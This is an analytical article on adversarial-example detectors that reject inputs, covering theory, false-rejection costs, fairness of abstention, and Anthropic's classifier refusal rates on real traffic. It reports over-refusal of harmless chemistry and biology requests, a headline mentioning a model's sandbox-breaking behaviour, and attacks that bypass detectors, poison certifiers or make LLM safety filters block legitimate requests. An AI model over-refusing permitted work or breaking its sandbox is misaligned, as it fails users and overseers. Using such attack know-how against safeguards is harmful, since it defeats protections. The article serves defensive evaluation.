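Spread evenly, an L2 budget of 3.0 allows the same change per value as the L-infinity budget when images are about 55 pixels a side. STL-10 photographs are originally 96 by 96, but the paper doesn't state the size at which the networks processed them. At 96 by 96, the L2 budget allows an even change of only 4.6/255 per value and rules out many images that the L-infinity budget allows. That could explain why the detector accepted only 37.6% of CW attacks on STL-10, a smaller share than for any L-infinity attack.

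The better result on STL-10 is therefore weak evidence that the detector resists L2 attacks there. The poor results on the smaller images don't show how much of the problem comes from the type of change. Testing CIFAR-10 at several L2 budgets, starting below 1.74, would help separate the two explanations. The paper also lists a PGD attack with an L2 budget of 3.0 but doesn't report its results, which would show whether the choice of attack mattered. Under either explanation, the detector stops almost no attacks on small images when attackers can make L2 changes as large as 3.0.

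### How a robust detector becomes a robust classifier

No experiment can try every attack, so it helps to have another way to judge whether a claim about a detector is plausible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* provides one by converting a detector that is robust at budget ε into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2.

The classifier searches within ε/2 of an altered image for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for it. If the alteration was at most ε/2, any image it finds is within ε of the original, so a robust detector must have labelled it correctly. If the classifier finds no such image, it picks a label at random.

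The proof needs the detector to accept the legitimate image, which is always in range, only to rule out a random label. Without that condition, a detector that rejected everything would count as perfectly robust, but the classifier built from it would guess at random, and with ten classes it would be right 10% of the time. Similarly, if a detector rejects 5% of legitimate images, the proof does not cover those images.

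The argument works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including L-infinity and L2. Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover adversarial patches, which alter one region of an image as much as the attacker likes, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy that inequality.

The new classifier is far too slow to use. With ε = 8/255, it has to search changes of up to 4/255, so each of the 3,072 values in a stored CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels. That gives up to 9³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²⁹³¹. Following gradients is much faster, but it can miss an accepted image because the search can stop at one of the many local peaks or dips in a neural network's output.

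The conversion also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. This detector is robust at ε wherever the classifier was robust, but it also rejects legitimate images close to a class boundary. If we ignore computing time, detecting attacks is therefore as hard as classifying correctly under attacks half as large.

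### Checking claims about detectors

A strong claim about a detector implies an equally strong claim about a classifier, and researchers know much more about how robust classifiers are. Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For those that didn't report robust accuracy directly, he estimated it from

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false rejection rate + bypass rate + error rate on unaltered images)

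The formula may count some images twice, so a paper's real claim can be stronger than the estimate. He then compared each claim with the accuracy of the best classifier available at half the budget. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table shows four of these comparisons. The Mahalanobis detector is the full version, not the simplified one that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked.

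| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

Most of these papers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as claims about all attacks within the budget. This is harsh on papers that claimed less, but an operator needs to know whether a detector withstands all such attacks. Either the designers had unknowingly found a way to build much better classifiers, or stronger attacks would defeat their detectors. Later tests broke many of the detectors.

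The main objection is that the implied classifier is impossibly slow, and unlimited computing time might make robustness much easier to achieve, so perhaps its high accuracy shouldn't surprise us. Tramèr accepts that nobody has ruled this out but thinks the evidence points the other way. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images it learns from but fails on new ones, which suggests that it lacks data rather than computing power. Building the slow classifier requires no data beyond what the detector used.

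The same check applies to Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results. On CIFAR-10, their false rejection rate was 5.6%, their bypass rate under PGD was 57.2% and the primary classifier's error rate was 6.6%. That implies a robust accuracy of at least 31%, well below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached at 4/255. The claim is believable but modest. Passing the check doesn't prove a claim is correct, since a weak detector can also have an exaggerated bypass result.

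The reduction doesn't account for how much computing power each side has. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) include this in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* Their attacker can submit any input, not just a slightly altered one, so Tramèr's argument doesn't apply. They prove that if one side has roughly the square of the other's computing power, every learnable classification task has either a defence, or an attack that fools every weaker defender with inputs that look ordinary.

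The defence in Gluch and colleagues' proof compares two classifiers. It trains an ordinary classifier and keeps a separate defender, which labels inputs and can also flag them as suspicious. For each input, it tosses a private coin to decide whether to use the defender's flag or to flag any disagreement between the two labels. Gluch and colleagues point out that disagreement reveals an error only because each input has a single correct label. Two different answers to a request for a poem could both be good, so the proof doesn't extend to systems that generate text. It also doesn't establish whether the defence or the attack exists for a particular task, such as labelling photographs.

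### What rejection can add in theory

Tramèr's result leaves open whether the option to reject makes a robust system easier to learn. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) study this question for tasks with two labels. They count an error if the system rejects or mislabels an unaltered input, or if it accepts and mislabels an altered one. Their bounds depend on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A class with a higher VC dimension usually needs more training examples.

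For a system that can reject but otherwise works in the usual way, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the robust error is at most

(2ⱽ log n + log(1/δ)) / n

where n is the number of training examples and V is the VC dimension of a class of pass-or-fail tests built from the classifiers. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with V. Raising V from 10 to 20 raises 2ⱽ from about 1,000 to about a million. The best earlier bound for classifiers that never reject has the same exponential form. Rejection does relax the starting assumption, because some system in the class now has to be free of robust errors only when it may reject altered inputs. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that learning really needs so many examples.

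The bound improves greatly if the system can also train on the batch of unlabelled inputs it has to judge, some of them possibly altered, before answering. This is called transduction. The VC dimension of the original classifiers then replaces the exponential term. The guarantee requires that some classifier in the class makes no errors under changes of up to 2ε/3, whereas transduction without rejection requires one that is robust to changes of up to 2ε.

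The proof uses a point q one third of the way from the original image x to the altered image z, so q is at most ε/3 from x and at most 2ε/3 from z. Suppose a classifier labels q correctly and gives the same label to everything within ε/3 of q. The system rejects z if any image within ε/3 of z has a different label from z. Since q and z are at most 2ε/3 apart, at least one image is within ε/3 of both, and the classifier labels it correctly. If the system accepts z, z has the same label as that image, so its label is correct. If z is unaltered, q and z are the same image, and the system accepts it with the correct label.

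The system receives z but not x, so it can't determine where q is. It has to find a classifier that keeps the same label around every point where q could be, and such a classifier may not exist. The theorem guarantees a low error only if the system finds one.

Palumbo and colleagues turned this into a practical method. It adversarially trains a network on both labelled training images and unlabelled test images, then rejects inputs close to a class boundary, as the CPR method of Chen and colleagues does. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. For robust accuracy, rejecting an altered image counts as a success and rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error.

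| Defence | Robust accuracy | Inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% | None |
| Adversarial training with rejection | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| Best method with transduction only | 54.1% | None |
| Transduction and rejection | 73.9% | 20.8% |

The best figure is below the 79% that Tramèr's comparison suggests is attainable, which makes it more credible. The benefit of rejection alone is less certain. In a separate test of an adversarially trained network with rejection, robust accuracy was 59.2% under AutoAttack but 45.8% under an attack designed around the rejection rule. The 45.8% is hard to reconcile with the 63.4% in the table, which comes from the same kind of attack. If 45.8% is right, rejection added only one percentage point to the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training. The test also shows that an evaluation can overstate robustness, here by 13 points, when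 it uses a strong attack that ignores the option to reject.

Combining the two methods also takes a lot of computation. A two-classifier detector can judge a photograph in milliseconds, but transduction requires retraining a network for each new batch of inputs. That might suit an image archive that can be processed slowly, but not a service that has to answer users immediately.

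## How many legitimate inputs are rejected, and whose

A detector in everyday use receives mostly legitimate inputs, so even a low false rejection rate can turn away far more ordinary users than attackers. Suppose a service receives one million images, of which 100 are attacks. The detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far wrongly rejected 5.55% of legitimate CIFAR-10 images and caught 42.8% of PGD attacks designed to evade it. At those rates, it would reject about 55,500 legitimate images and 43 attacks, so about one in 1,300 rejected images would be an attack.

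If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate, then

share of rejections that are attacks = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With a false rejection rate of 0.1% and the same detection rate, the service would reject about 1,000 legitimate images and 43 attacks, so one rejection in 24 would be an attack. But the detection rate would fall, because the higher threshold needed to reject fewer legitimate images would also let more attacks through.

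Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured this loss. Their detector caught 38.8% of attacks at a false rejection rate of 5%, but only 21.5% at 1%. At 0.1%, the threshold is higher still, so it can catch at most 21.5%. The table applies these rates to the million images.

| False rejection rate | Detection rate | Legitimate images rejected | Attacks stopped | Legitimate rejections per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
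| 5.55% | 42.8% | 55,500 | 43 | 1,300 |
| 5% | 38.8% | 50,000 | 39 | 1,290 |
| 1% | 21.5% | 10,000 | 22 | 460 |
| 0.1% | At most 21.5% | 1,000 | At most 22 | At least 46 |

Raising the rejection rate from 1% to 5% rejects 40,000 more legitimate images and stops only 17 more attacks, or about 2,300 rejections for each extra attack stopped. Leaving aside the rejections that spare a user a wrong answer, this is worthwhile only if a successful attack does roughly 2,300 times as much harm as a false rejection. That may be true of a system that unlocks a bank vault, but not of a photo album.

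The attack rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If one image in 100 were an attack, about 7% of the images rejected at the first row's rates would be attacks.

A rate of 0.1% would also be hard to set and to check. The test included 2,000 legitimate images, so a 0.1% rate would mean about two rejections. To set a threshold for that rate, the formula of Yun and colleagues needs at least 999 calibration images. The CIFAR-10 calibration set has 7,500 images, or about 750 per label, so with a separate threshold for each label the system would reject nothing. The 5.55% rate is itself an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, or 8,000 rejections per million images.

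### Why test results look better

Attacks make up a much larger share of inputs in research tests than in actual use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector on 2,000 legitimate images and 1,000 attacked ones. At their rates, it would reject about 111 legitimate images and 428 attacked ones, so 79% of its rejections would be attacks. With equal numbers of each, as in the tests of Osakabe and colleagues, that share would be 89%. In the stream of one million images, attacks would make up less than 0.1% of the same detector's rejections at the same thresholds.

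The detection rate and the false rejection rate don't depend on the proportion of inputs that are attacks, but accuracy, the F1 score and the share of rejections that are attacks all do. Li and Shoukry report that 96% of the CIFAR-10 images their method rejected were adversarial. Assuming half their test images were attacks, the same method applied to a million images, 100 of them attacks, would catch 97 attacks and reject about 40,400 legitimate images, so 0.24% of the rejected images would be adversarial.

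Accuracy is misleading in the other direction. A system that never rejects anything would correctly classify 99.99% of the million images as normal or adversarial, while the detector with 55,500 false rejections would classify 94.4% correctly.

Testing on so many attacks makes sense because a handful would be too few to measure the detection rate, and collecting 1,000 at a rate of one in 10,000 would take ten million images. But if a paper reports only a figure that depends on the mix of attacks and legitimate inputs, readers have to guess that mix to work out how many legitimate users the system would reject.

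### Repeated use

Most people use a service more than once. A user who sends 20 legitimate inputs, each with a 5% chance of rejection, has a 64% chance of at least one rejection (1 − 0.95²⁰). At a rejection rate of 1% the chance is 18%, and at 0.1% it is 2%.

If 5% of legitimate inputs were rejected independently, about 64% of users would have at least one rejection in 20 inputs. But rejections aren't independent. One person's photographs tend to share a camera, a place and a subject, so whatever makes the classifiers disagree about one of them probably affects the others too. Suppose 90% of users have a false rejection rate of 1%, and the other 10%, who use old cameras, have a rate of 41%. The average is still 5%, but only about 26% of users would have a rejection in 20 inputs. The users with old cameras would get about eight rejections each and account for 82% of all false rejections.

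An average rejection rate of 5% for legitimate inputs could mean that everyone occasionally has to try again, or that most people notice nothing and some can hardly use the service. Operators can tell these cases apart only by counting rejections per user as well as per input.

### Which inputs the two classifiers disagree about

If the system only compares labels, every false rejection is an image that at least one classifier gets wrong. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, such images make up at most 20.87% of the total, so roughly four fifths of legitimate images would never be rejected. The support score spreads false rejections slightly more widely, because it also rejects some images that both networks label correctly.

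Legitimate images are also rejected more often if they are noisy or come from classes that the second network never learned. Bagnall and colleagues found that harmless random noise raised their method's false rejection rate on CIFAR-10 more than eightfold.

The accuracy gap between the two classifiers, which guarantees some rejections, can also be wider for some groups of people. Suppose the second classifier is 7 percentage points less accurate than the primary one on most people's photographs, but 15 points less accurate on photographs of people with darker skin. The system must then reject at least 7% of the first set and at least 15% of the second.

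Separate thresholds for each predicted label don't prevent legitimate inputs from some groups of users being rejected more often than others. They equalise the rejection rate between "cat" and "ship", but within each label, users with old cameras could still have 41% of their legitimate inputs rejected and everyone else 1%.

Whether two-classifier detectors treat groups of people differently is an open question. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report one false rejection rate per dataset, without separating easy images from hard ones, and their datasets contain animals, vehicles and house numbers, so their results couldn't show a difference between groups of people. A test would need many images from each group. If a detector rejects 5 of 100 legitimate images from one group, the true rate could be from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so a test of that size could easily miss a group whose rate is twice the average.

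### Unequal effects of abstaining

Researchers have measured group differences in single classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Abstaining is similar to rejecting an input when two classifiers disagree, but this evidence doesn't come from two-classifier detectors.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text on which classifiers are known to learn shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. Those patients may not have been treated yet.

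They divided each dataset into groups by the correct label and the shortcut, for example patients with fluid and no device. They raised the confidence threshold step by step and measured each group's accuracy on the inputs the classifier still answered. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy often gained little or got worse.

The accuracy gap between groups widened even where accuracy rose in every group. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. This cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group, compared with more than three quarters in the next-worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier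 abstained more, because its most confident answers for that group were more likely to be wrong than its less confident ones.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. The classifier abstains when the margin lies between −τ and τ, where τ is the confidence threshold. They prove that raising τ steadily improves accuracy in a group that starts at 50% or more and steadily reduces it in a group that starts below 50%, provided the distribution of the group's margins is symmetric and meets a further condition on its shape.

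Two invented groups show how this works. In the first, the margins are spread evenly between −1 and 3, and in the second between −3 and 1:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstaining | 75% | 25% |
| Share of inputs rejected at τ = 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| Accuracy on the remaining inputs | 83% | 17% |

The system rejects the same share of both groups, but the first gets better answers and the second gets worse ones. An operator checking whether a system treats groups equally therefore has to look at the answers each group receives as well as the rejection rates.

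Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but chooses which inputs to answer without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. Training a classifier to minimise its worst group's error instead of its average error helped, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. However, this training requires a group label for each example. Jones and colleagues leave the fairness of unequal rejection rates to future work.

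Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, used one dataset to predict whether someone has a high income and another to predict whether a criminal defendant in Wisconsin will reoffend. The classifiers had to answer at least about 80% of cases. The ordinary version rejected the cases it was least sure about.

On the income data, this raised the accuracy of a random forest classifier from 78% to 83%. But the false negative rate, the share of high earners wrongly predicted to have a low income, fell only for white men and rose for other groups. The gap between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points, wider than when the classifier made a prediction for every case.

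Their alternative, IFAC, also rejects predictions that look unfair. It first searches for subgroups that the classifier seems to treat differently, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. For a person in such a subgroup, it finds the 10 most similar white men and the 10 most similar people from other groups. If the share with a high income differs by more than 30 percentage points between these two sets, it counts the prediction as unfair. IFAC rejects unfair predictions made with high confidence and reverses those made with low confidence. Among predictions that seem fair, it rejects only those made with low confidence.

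IFAC halved the largest gap in false negative rates, to 20 percentage points, but accuracy was 80% instead of 83%. The effect was weaker on the reoffending data. An image service would struggle to use IFAC because it requires each person's sex and race. IFAC can also distribute rejections less equally, since making the accepted answers fairer may require rejecting more people from the groups that the classifier treats worst.

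Small groups have a further disadvantage because there is less data about them, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026). If 700 of 1,000 similar people repaid a loan, the true rate is probably between 67% and 73%. If 7 of 10 people in a small group did, the rate could be from about 35% to 93%. A system that abstains when uncertain will reject the small group more often, even if its members are just as reliable. The paper proposes borrowing evidence from the larger groups these people belong to, and abstaining only when the data rule out every consistent answer. It also criticizes most work on fair abstention for checking only broad groups, which can hide differences between smaller ones.

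How these findings carry over depends on what the second classifier has learned. If both classifiers rely on the chest tube, they will agree that an untreated patient, who has no tube, has no fluid, and the system will return a wrong answer with high confidence. If only the primary classifier relies on the tube, the two will disagree and the system will reject the X-ray. Untreated patients will then have more X-rays rejected than other patients, but they will get fewer wrong answers than if both classifiers relied on the tube. They are better off as long as a doctor is available to read the rejected X-rays.

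### Refusals on real traffic

The best deployment figures come from classifiers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, uses to screen text for harmful requests, such as help with making chemical weapons. These systems don't look for altered images or compare two labels for the same object, but the figures show how often a screen based on several classifiers turns real users away.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system with two classifiers. One checks the user's request, the other checks the reply as the chatbot writes it, and either can stop the exchange. Each can therefore add false rejections. Requiring both to flag an exchange before stopping it would reject fewer exchanges.

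An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. After the researchers added more harmless training examples and adjusted the thresholds, a version with the same purpose refused about 1.74%. Another version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is so small, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

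The added refusals fell more heavily on people asking about chemistry. In a test on 1,000 public conversations about chemistry, the chatbot refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, nine times the increase in refusals they caused in general traffic. If these blocks were independent, someone who had 20 chemistry conversations would have a 50% chance of at least one block, compared with 7% for someone who had 20 general conversations.

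False rejections were even more common on difficult questions. The rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, which are written for experts. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers aren't capable enough in advanced chemistry to recognize that the questions are harmless. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness.

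Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed how the classifiers work together. A probe, which is a simple linear formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity, scores every exchange at almost no cost. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

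In an image detector, disagreement between the two classifiers leads to rejection, but here it can prevent rejection. If the probe gives a logit of 2.0 and the second classifier gives −3.0, the final score is −0.25, so the system can accept a user's input even though the probe scored it as suspicious.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector has almost the same percentage as its false rejection rate, but here the 5.5% mostly uses computing time, because only about one in 110 of those exchanges would be refused.

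The paper presents 0.05% as a large improvement on the earlier 0.38%, but its comparison of four systems suggests that the new design accounts for only part of the improvement. High-risk vulnerabilities are attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
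| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a combined score | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The system in the first row has the same basic design as that of Sharma and colleagues, but it refused 0.073% of traffic, while theirs added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Most of the fall must therefore come from other changes, such as retrained classifiers, different thresholds or different traffic. The final system refused more traffic than the two before it. It was also the hardest to break, but the evidence for this is limited because its figure is based on one vulnerability and the second row's on two.

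The researchers had set the thresholds for the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One then refused 0.073% of real traffic and the other 0.038%. Two systems with the same false rejection rate on calibration data can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two in use.

These traffic figures are upper limits on wrongful refusals rather than false rejection rates, because some of the refused requests were presumably harmful. If the system flags 0.05% of a million requests, it wrongly refuses at most 500. If 100 of the million are harmful and it catches them all, one refusal in five is justified, compared with one in 1,300 for the image detector.

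Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5, a newer model, were tuned conservatively and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they are triggered, the system passes the request to a less capable model. The 5% limit is a hundred times the 0.05% rate, but it counts sessions, which can include many requests. With 20 independent requests per session, safeguards triggered by 0.25% of requests would affect 4.9% of sessions. Fable 5's safeguards also cover more subjects, including cybersecurity and most biology research.

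Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got the weaker model, which was among the obvious errors. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and cut the number of biology requests passed to another model by about 85% in testing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology stayed restricted. The company said some false positives would inevitably remain.

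Anthropic then reduced blocking twice more. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company began allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities. Some of the reduction therefore came from a looser policy rather than more accurate detection of harmful requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks overall for the next version, Fable 5.2, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

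All these figures come from the company, and they are relative. A 60% cut could be from 5% to 2% or from 0.5% to 0.2%, so we can't tell from them how many legitimate users still get the weaker model.

Averages also don't show which users are affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers ran Fable 5 on standard benchmarks, the share of tasks passed to the weaker model varied widely and reached 100% on ProgramBench. A programmer whose daily work resembled that benchmark could get the weaker model every time, even when fewer than 5% of sessions overall are passed to it.

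## What happens to a user after a rejection

The harm from a false rejection depends on what the system offers instead. When the safeguards on Fable 5 wrongly flag a harmless request, the user still gets an answer from a less capable model. A bank that rejects a customer's face at login may leave that person without access to their money.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide fallbacks into two groups. Some keep the system answering but lower the quality of the answers, such as a simpler model or a set of fixed rules. Others protect quality but make answers slower, more expensive or unavailable, such as human review or refusal. If the system rejects a share a of its inputs,

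average quality = (1 − a) × model's quality + a × fallback's quality

average cost = model's cost + a × fallback's cost

The model runs on every input, so a fallback adds to the total processing time. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. At that ratio, a system that sends 5% of its inputs to people takes, on average, about 51 times as long per input as the model alone.

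The first formula is optimistic if it uses the fallback's average quality, because rejected inputs are harder than average. A robust model that labels 88% of all images correctly may do much worse on those where the two classifiers disagree.

A useful fallback after a rejection needs new information, such as another photograph, a different model or a person's judgement. The second classifier has already labelled the image, but if the system compares labels and returns the second classifier's whenever they differ, it will always return that classifier's label, because the two labels are the same when the classifiers agree. The primary classifier then has no effect on the output.

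| Fallback | What the user loses | What the operator pays | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | A few seconds, if the next one works | Very little | Another attempt |
| Slower or more robust model | A short wait, perhaps some accuracy | Computing time | A different model to attack |
| Human review | Minutes or days, and some privacy | Wages | A way to fill the queue |
| Safe default | Convenience or speed | Poorer service | Control over when the default applies |
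| Refusal | Access | Complaints and lost customers | A way to lock people out |

### Trying again

A retry works well when the cause of the rejection was temporary, such as a blurred photograph. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of rejection, only 0.25% of users would fail twice in a row. But if, as before, 90% of users had a rejection rate of 1% and the 10% with old cameras had a rate of 41%, about 1.7% of users would fail twice, nearly all of them with old cameras.

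Attackers can retry too, and each response can help them improve the next attempt. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), attackers who could see a network's output scores fooled undefended ImageNet classifiers almost every time. With a defence that adds randomness inside the network, VGG19 still labelled 22.2% of images correctly after 10,000 queries.

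Other defences distort the scores that the attacker sees. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) shows that adaptive attackers can bypass even the leading defence of this kind that needs no access to the model. Randomness can also help the attacker. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same input until it was mislabelled.

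A limit on attempts is simpler, but it can let an attacker lock out a legitimate user. If a bank locks an account after three rejected faces, anyone who knows the customer's username can trigger the lock by submitting three bad photographs.

An automatic retry can also remove a useful warning. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested a safeguard for language models that schedule machine maintenance. One check compares the model's decision about urgency with the decision a fixed rule derives from the same sensor data, which is similar to comparing the labels of two classifiers. If the decisions differ, the model tries once more, and if they still differ, the case goes to a person.

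On ordinary data, five language models did not follow the rule in 41% to 65% of their first answers, but after one retry this check sent no cases to people.

An attack on the sensors turned the retry's benefit into a loss. The attack made failing machines look healthy, so the rule wrongly called for no action. Without the retry, the language model's more cautious answer differed from the rule's, and a person checked the machine. With the retry, the model adopted the rule's answer and the machine went unrepaired. The average cost rose from $205 to $840 per decision because each failure counted as a $50,000 loss. Asking a user for a new photograph is therefore safer than trying to get two models to give the same answer about the old one.

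### A face login and a moving car

A face login has several fallbacks that take little effort. After one rejection the customer can take another photograph, and after two the bank can ask for a password. However, the account is then only as secure as the password, because an attacker who has stolen the password can fail the face check on purpose and then log in.

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) examines systems that send each input to one of several models or experts. An attacker can target the choice of model or expert instead of any one model's answer. The paper proposes training losses that make this choice more robust.

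As a last resort, a member of the bank's staff compares the customer's face with an identity document. This check is harder to fool with small pixel changes, but the customer has to wait and let a stranger see the document. Refusing access instead saves staff time and protects the bank from impostors, but a wrongly rejected customer bears all the harm from the error.

A driving system can't reject an input and wait, as a login system can, because the car is still moving. Suppose it can't classify a road sign and asks the driver to take over. At 108 km/h, a driver who needs five seconds to respond will travel 150 metres before taking over. A driver who receives many false alarms may respond more slowly.

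Retrying adds almost no delay here, since the camera takes a new picture many times a second. Retrying helps with glare or a passing lorry but not with a mark on the sign itself, which appears in every picture.

The right default also depends on the road. Stopping may be sensible when the system can't identify an obstacle on a quiet street, but it is dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. If the system can't read a speed limit sign, slowing gradually is probably better than braking to the lowest limit the sign could show. An operator therefore needs several defaults and a way to choose between them that doesn't rely on the answer the system has just rejected.

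### The review queue

Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs a day, rejects 5% of them and has a person review each rejection for three minutes. That is 500 reviews, or 25 hours of work a day. Four reviewers working seven hours each can do 560 reviews, which is just enough to keep up. Cutting the rejection rate to 1% would reduce the work to five hours a day.

At £15 an hour, each review costs 75p and the whole queue costs £375 a day. When one input in 10,000 is an attack, the detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far rejects about 1,300 legitimate images for each attack it stops, and reviewing those images would cost about £975. Some of the reviews would also correct the primary classifier's ordinary errors.

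The wait matters more to users than the three minutes. Suppose an attacker causes 200 extra rejections a day. The reviewers then receive 700 cases a day and finish 560, so the backlog grows by 140 a day. After ten working days the backlog is 1,400 cases, and a new case waits two and a half days. The attacker has caused this delay by adding only about 2% to the service's traffic, without getting a wrong label for any image.

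Human review also means that a stranger sees the input. Someone who uploads a family photograph or a medical scan for automatic sorting may not expect that.

### Rejections provoked on purpose

Making two classifiers disagree is easier than making them agree on a wrong label, because an attacker only has to change one classifier's label.

Pairing a standard classifier with a robust one makes it especially easy for an attacker to cause rejections. Fenaux and colleagues measured average error rates under transferred attacks on CIFAR-10 of 77.4% for a standard classifier and about 14.8% for a robust one. At those rates, the two must disagree on at least 62.6% of the attacked images, so an outsider with no access to either network could cause rejections on most attempts.

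Lorenz and colleagues studied a different attack, made through the training data. They targeted a system that returns a label only if it can certify that no small change to the input would alter the label. Otherwise, the system uses a fallback. The attacker plants a hidden weakness during training and later activates it by adding a chosen mark to an input. Poisoned examples equal to 1% of the training data cut the share of marked images that the system could certify by up to 95 percentage points.

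The operator would have little reason to suspect anything. In one MNIST test where the attacker controlled the training, the network could still be certified on 95.6% of ordinary digits but only 10.5% of marked ones. Existing defences against hidden weaknesses had little or no effect when adapted to this problem.

Some of the results were worse than a high rejection rate, because a certificate shows only that a label is stable, so a wrong label can be certified. With one training method and the largest budget tested, poisoned data hardly reduced the certified share of marked digits, which stayed at 93.6%. But average accuracy on marked digits across the five budgets was only 8.8%, which means many of the certificates covered wrong labels.

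These attacks require some influence over training, but recent work on content filters shows that changing inputs can be enough. Zhang and Xiong (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, made a filter for chatbot requests wrongly block more than 97% of users' requests in one setting. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, did the same to filters that check images and text together, with success rates of up to 84% across four models. Their attacker had full access to each filter, which is realistic when the developer publishes the model.

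A rejection can deny access to someone other than the attacker. Shi and colleagues describe users who unknowingly include an altered picture in an ordinary request. They warn that repeated false alarms could lead people to stop trusting the filter or switch it off.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured the cost of rejections that an attacker triggers on purpose in their maintenance system. Another of its checks rejects predictions that don't fit a machine's recent history. This check normally rejected 2.7% of sensor readings, but an attack designed to trigger it raised the rate to 96.1% of queries. The average cost per decision rose from $6.90 on ordinary traffic to $43, all of it staff time. A different attack cost $587 per decision on a system protected only by careful instructions to the language model. In that setting, too many rejections were much cheaper than wrong decisions, provided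 enough staff were available.

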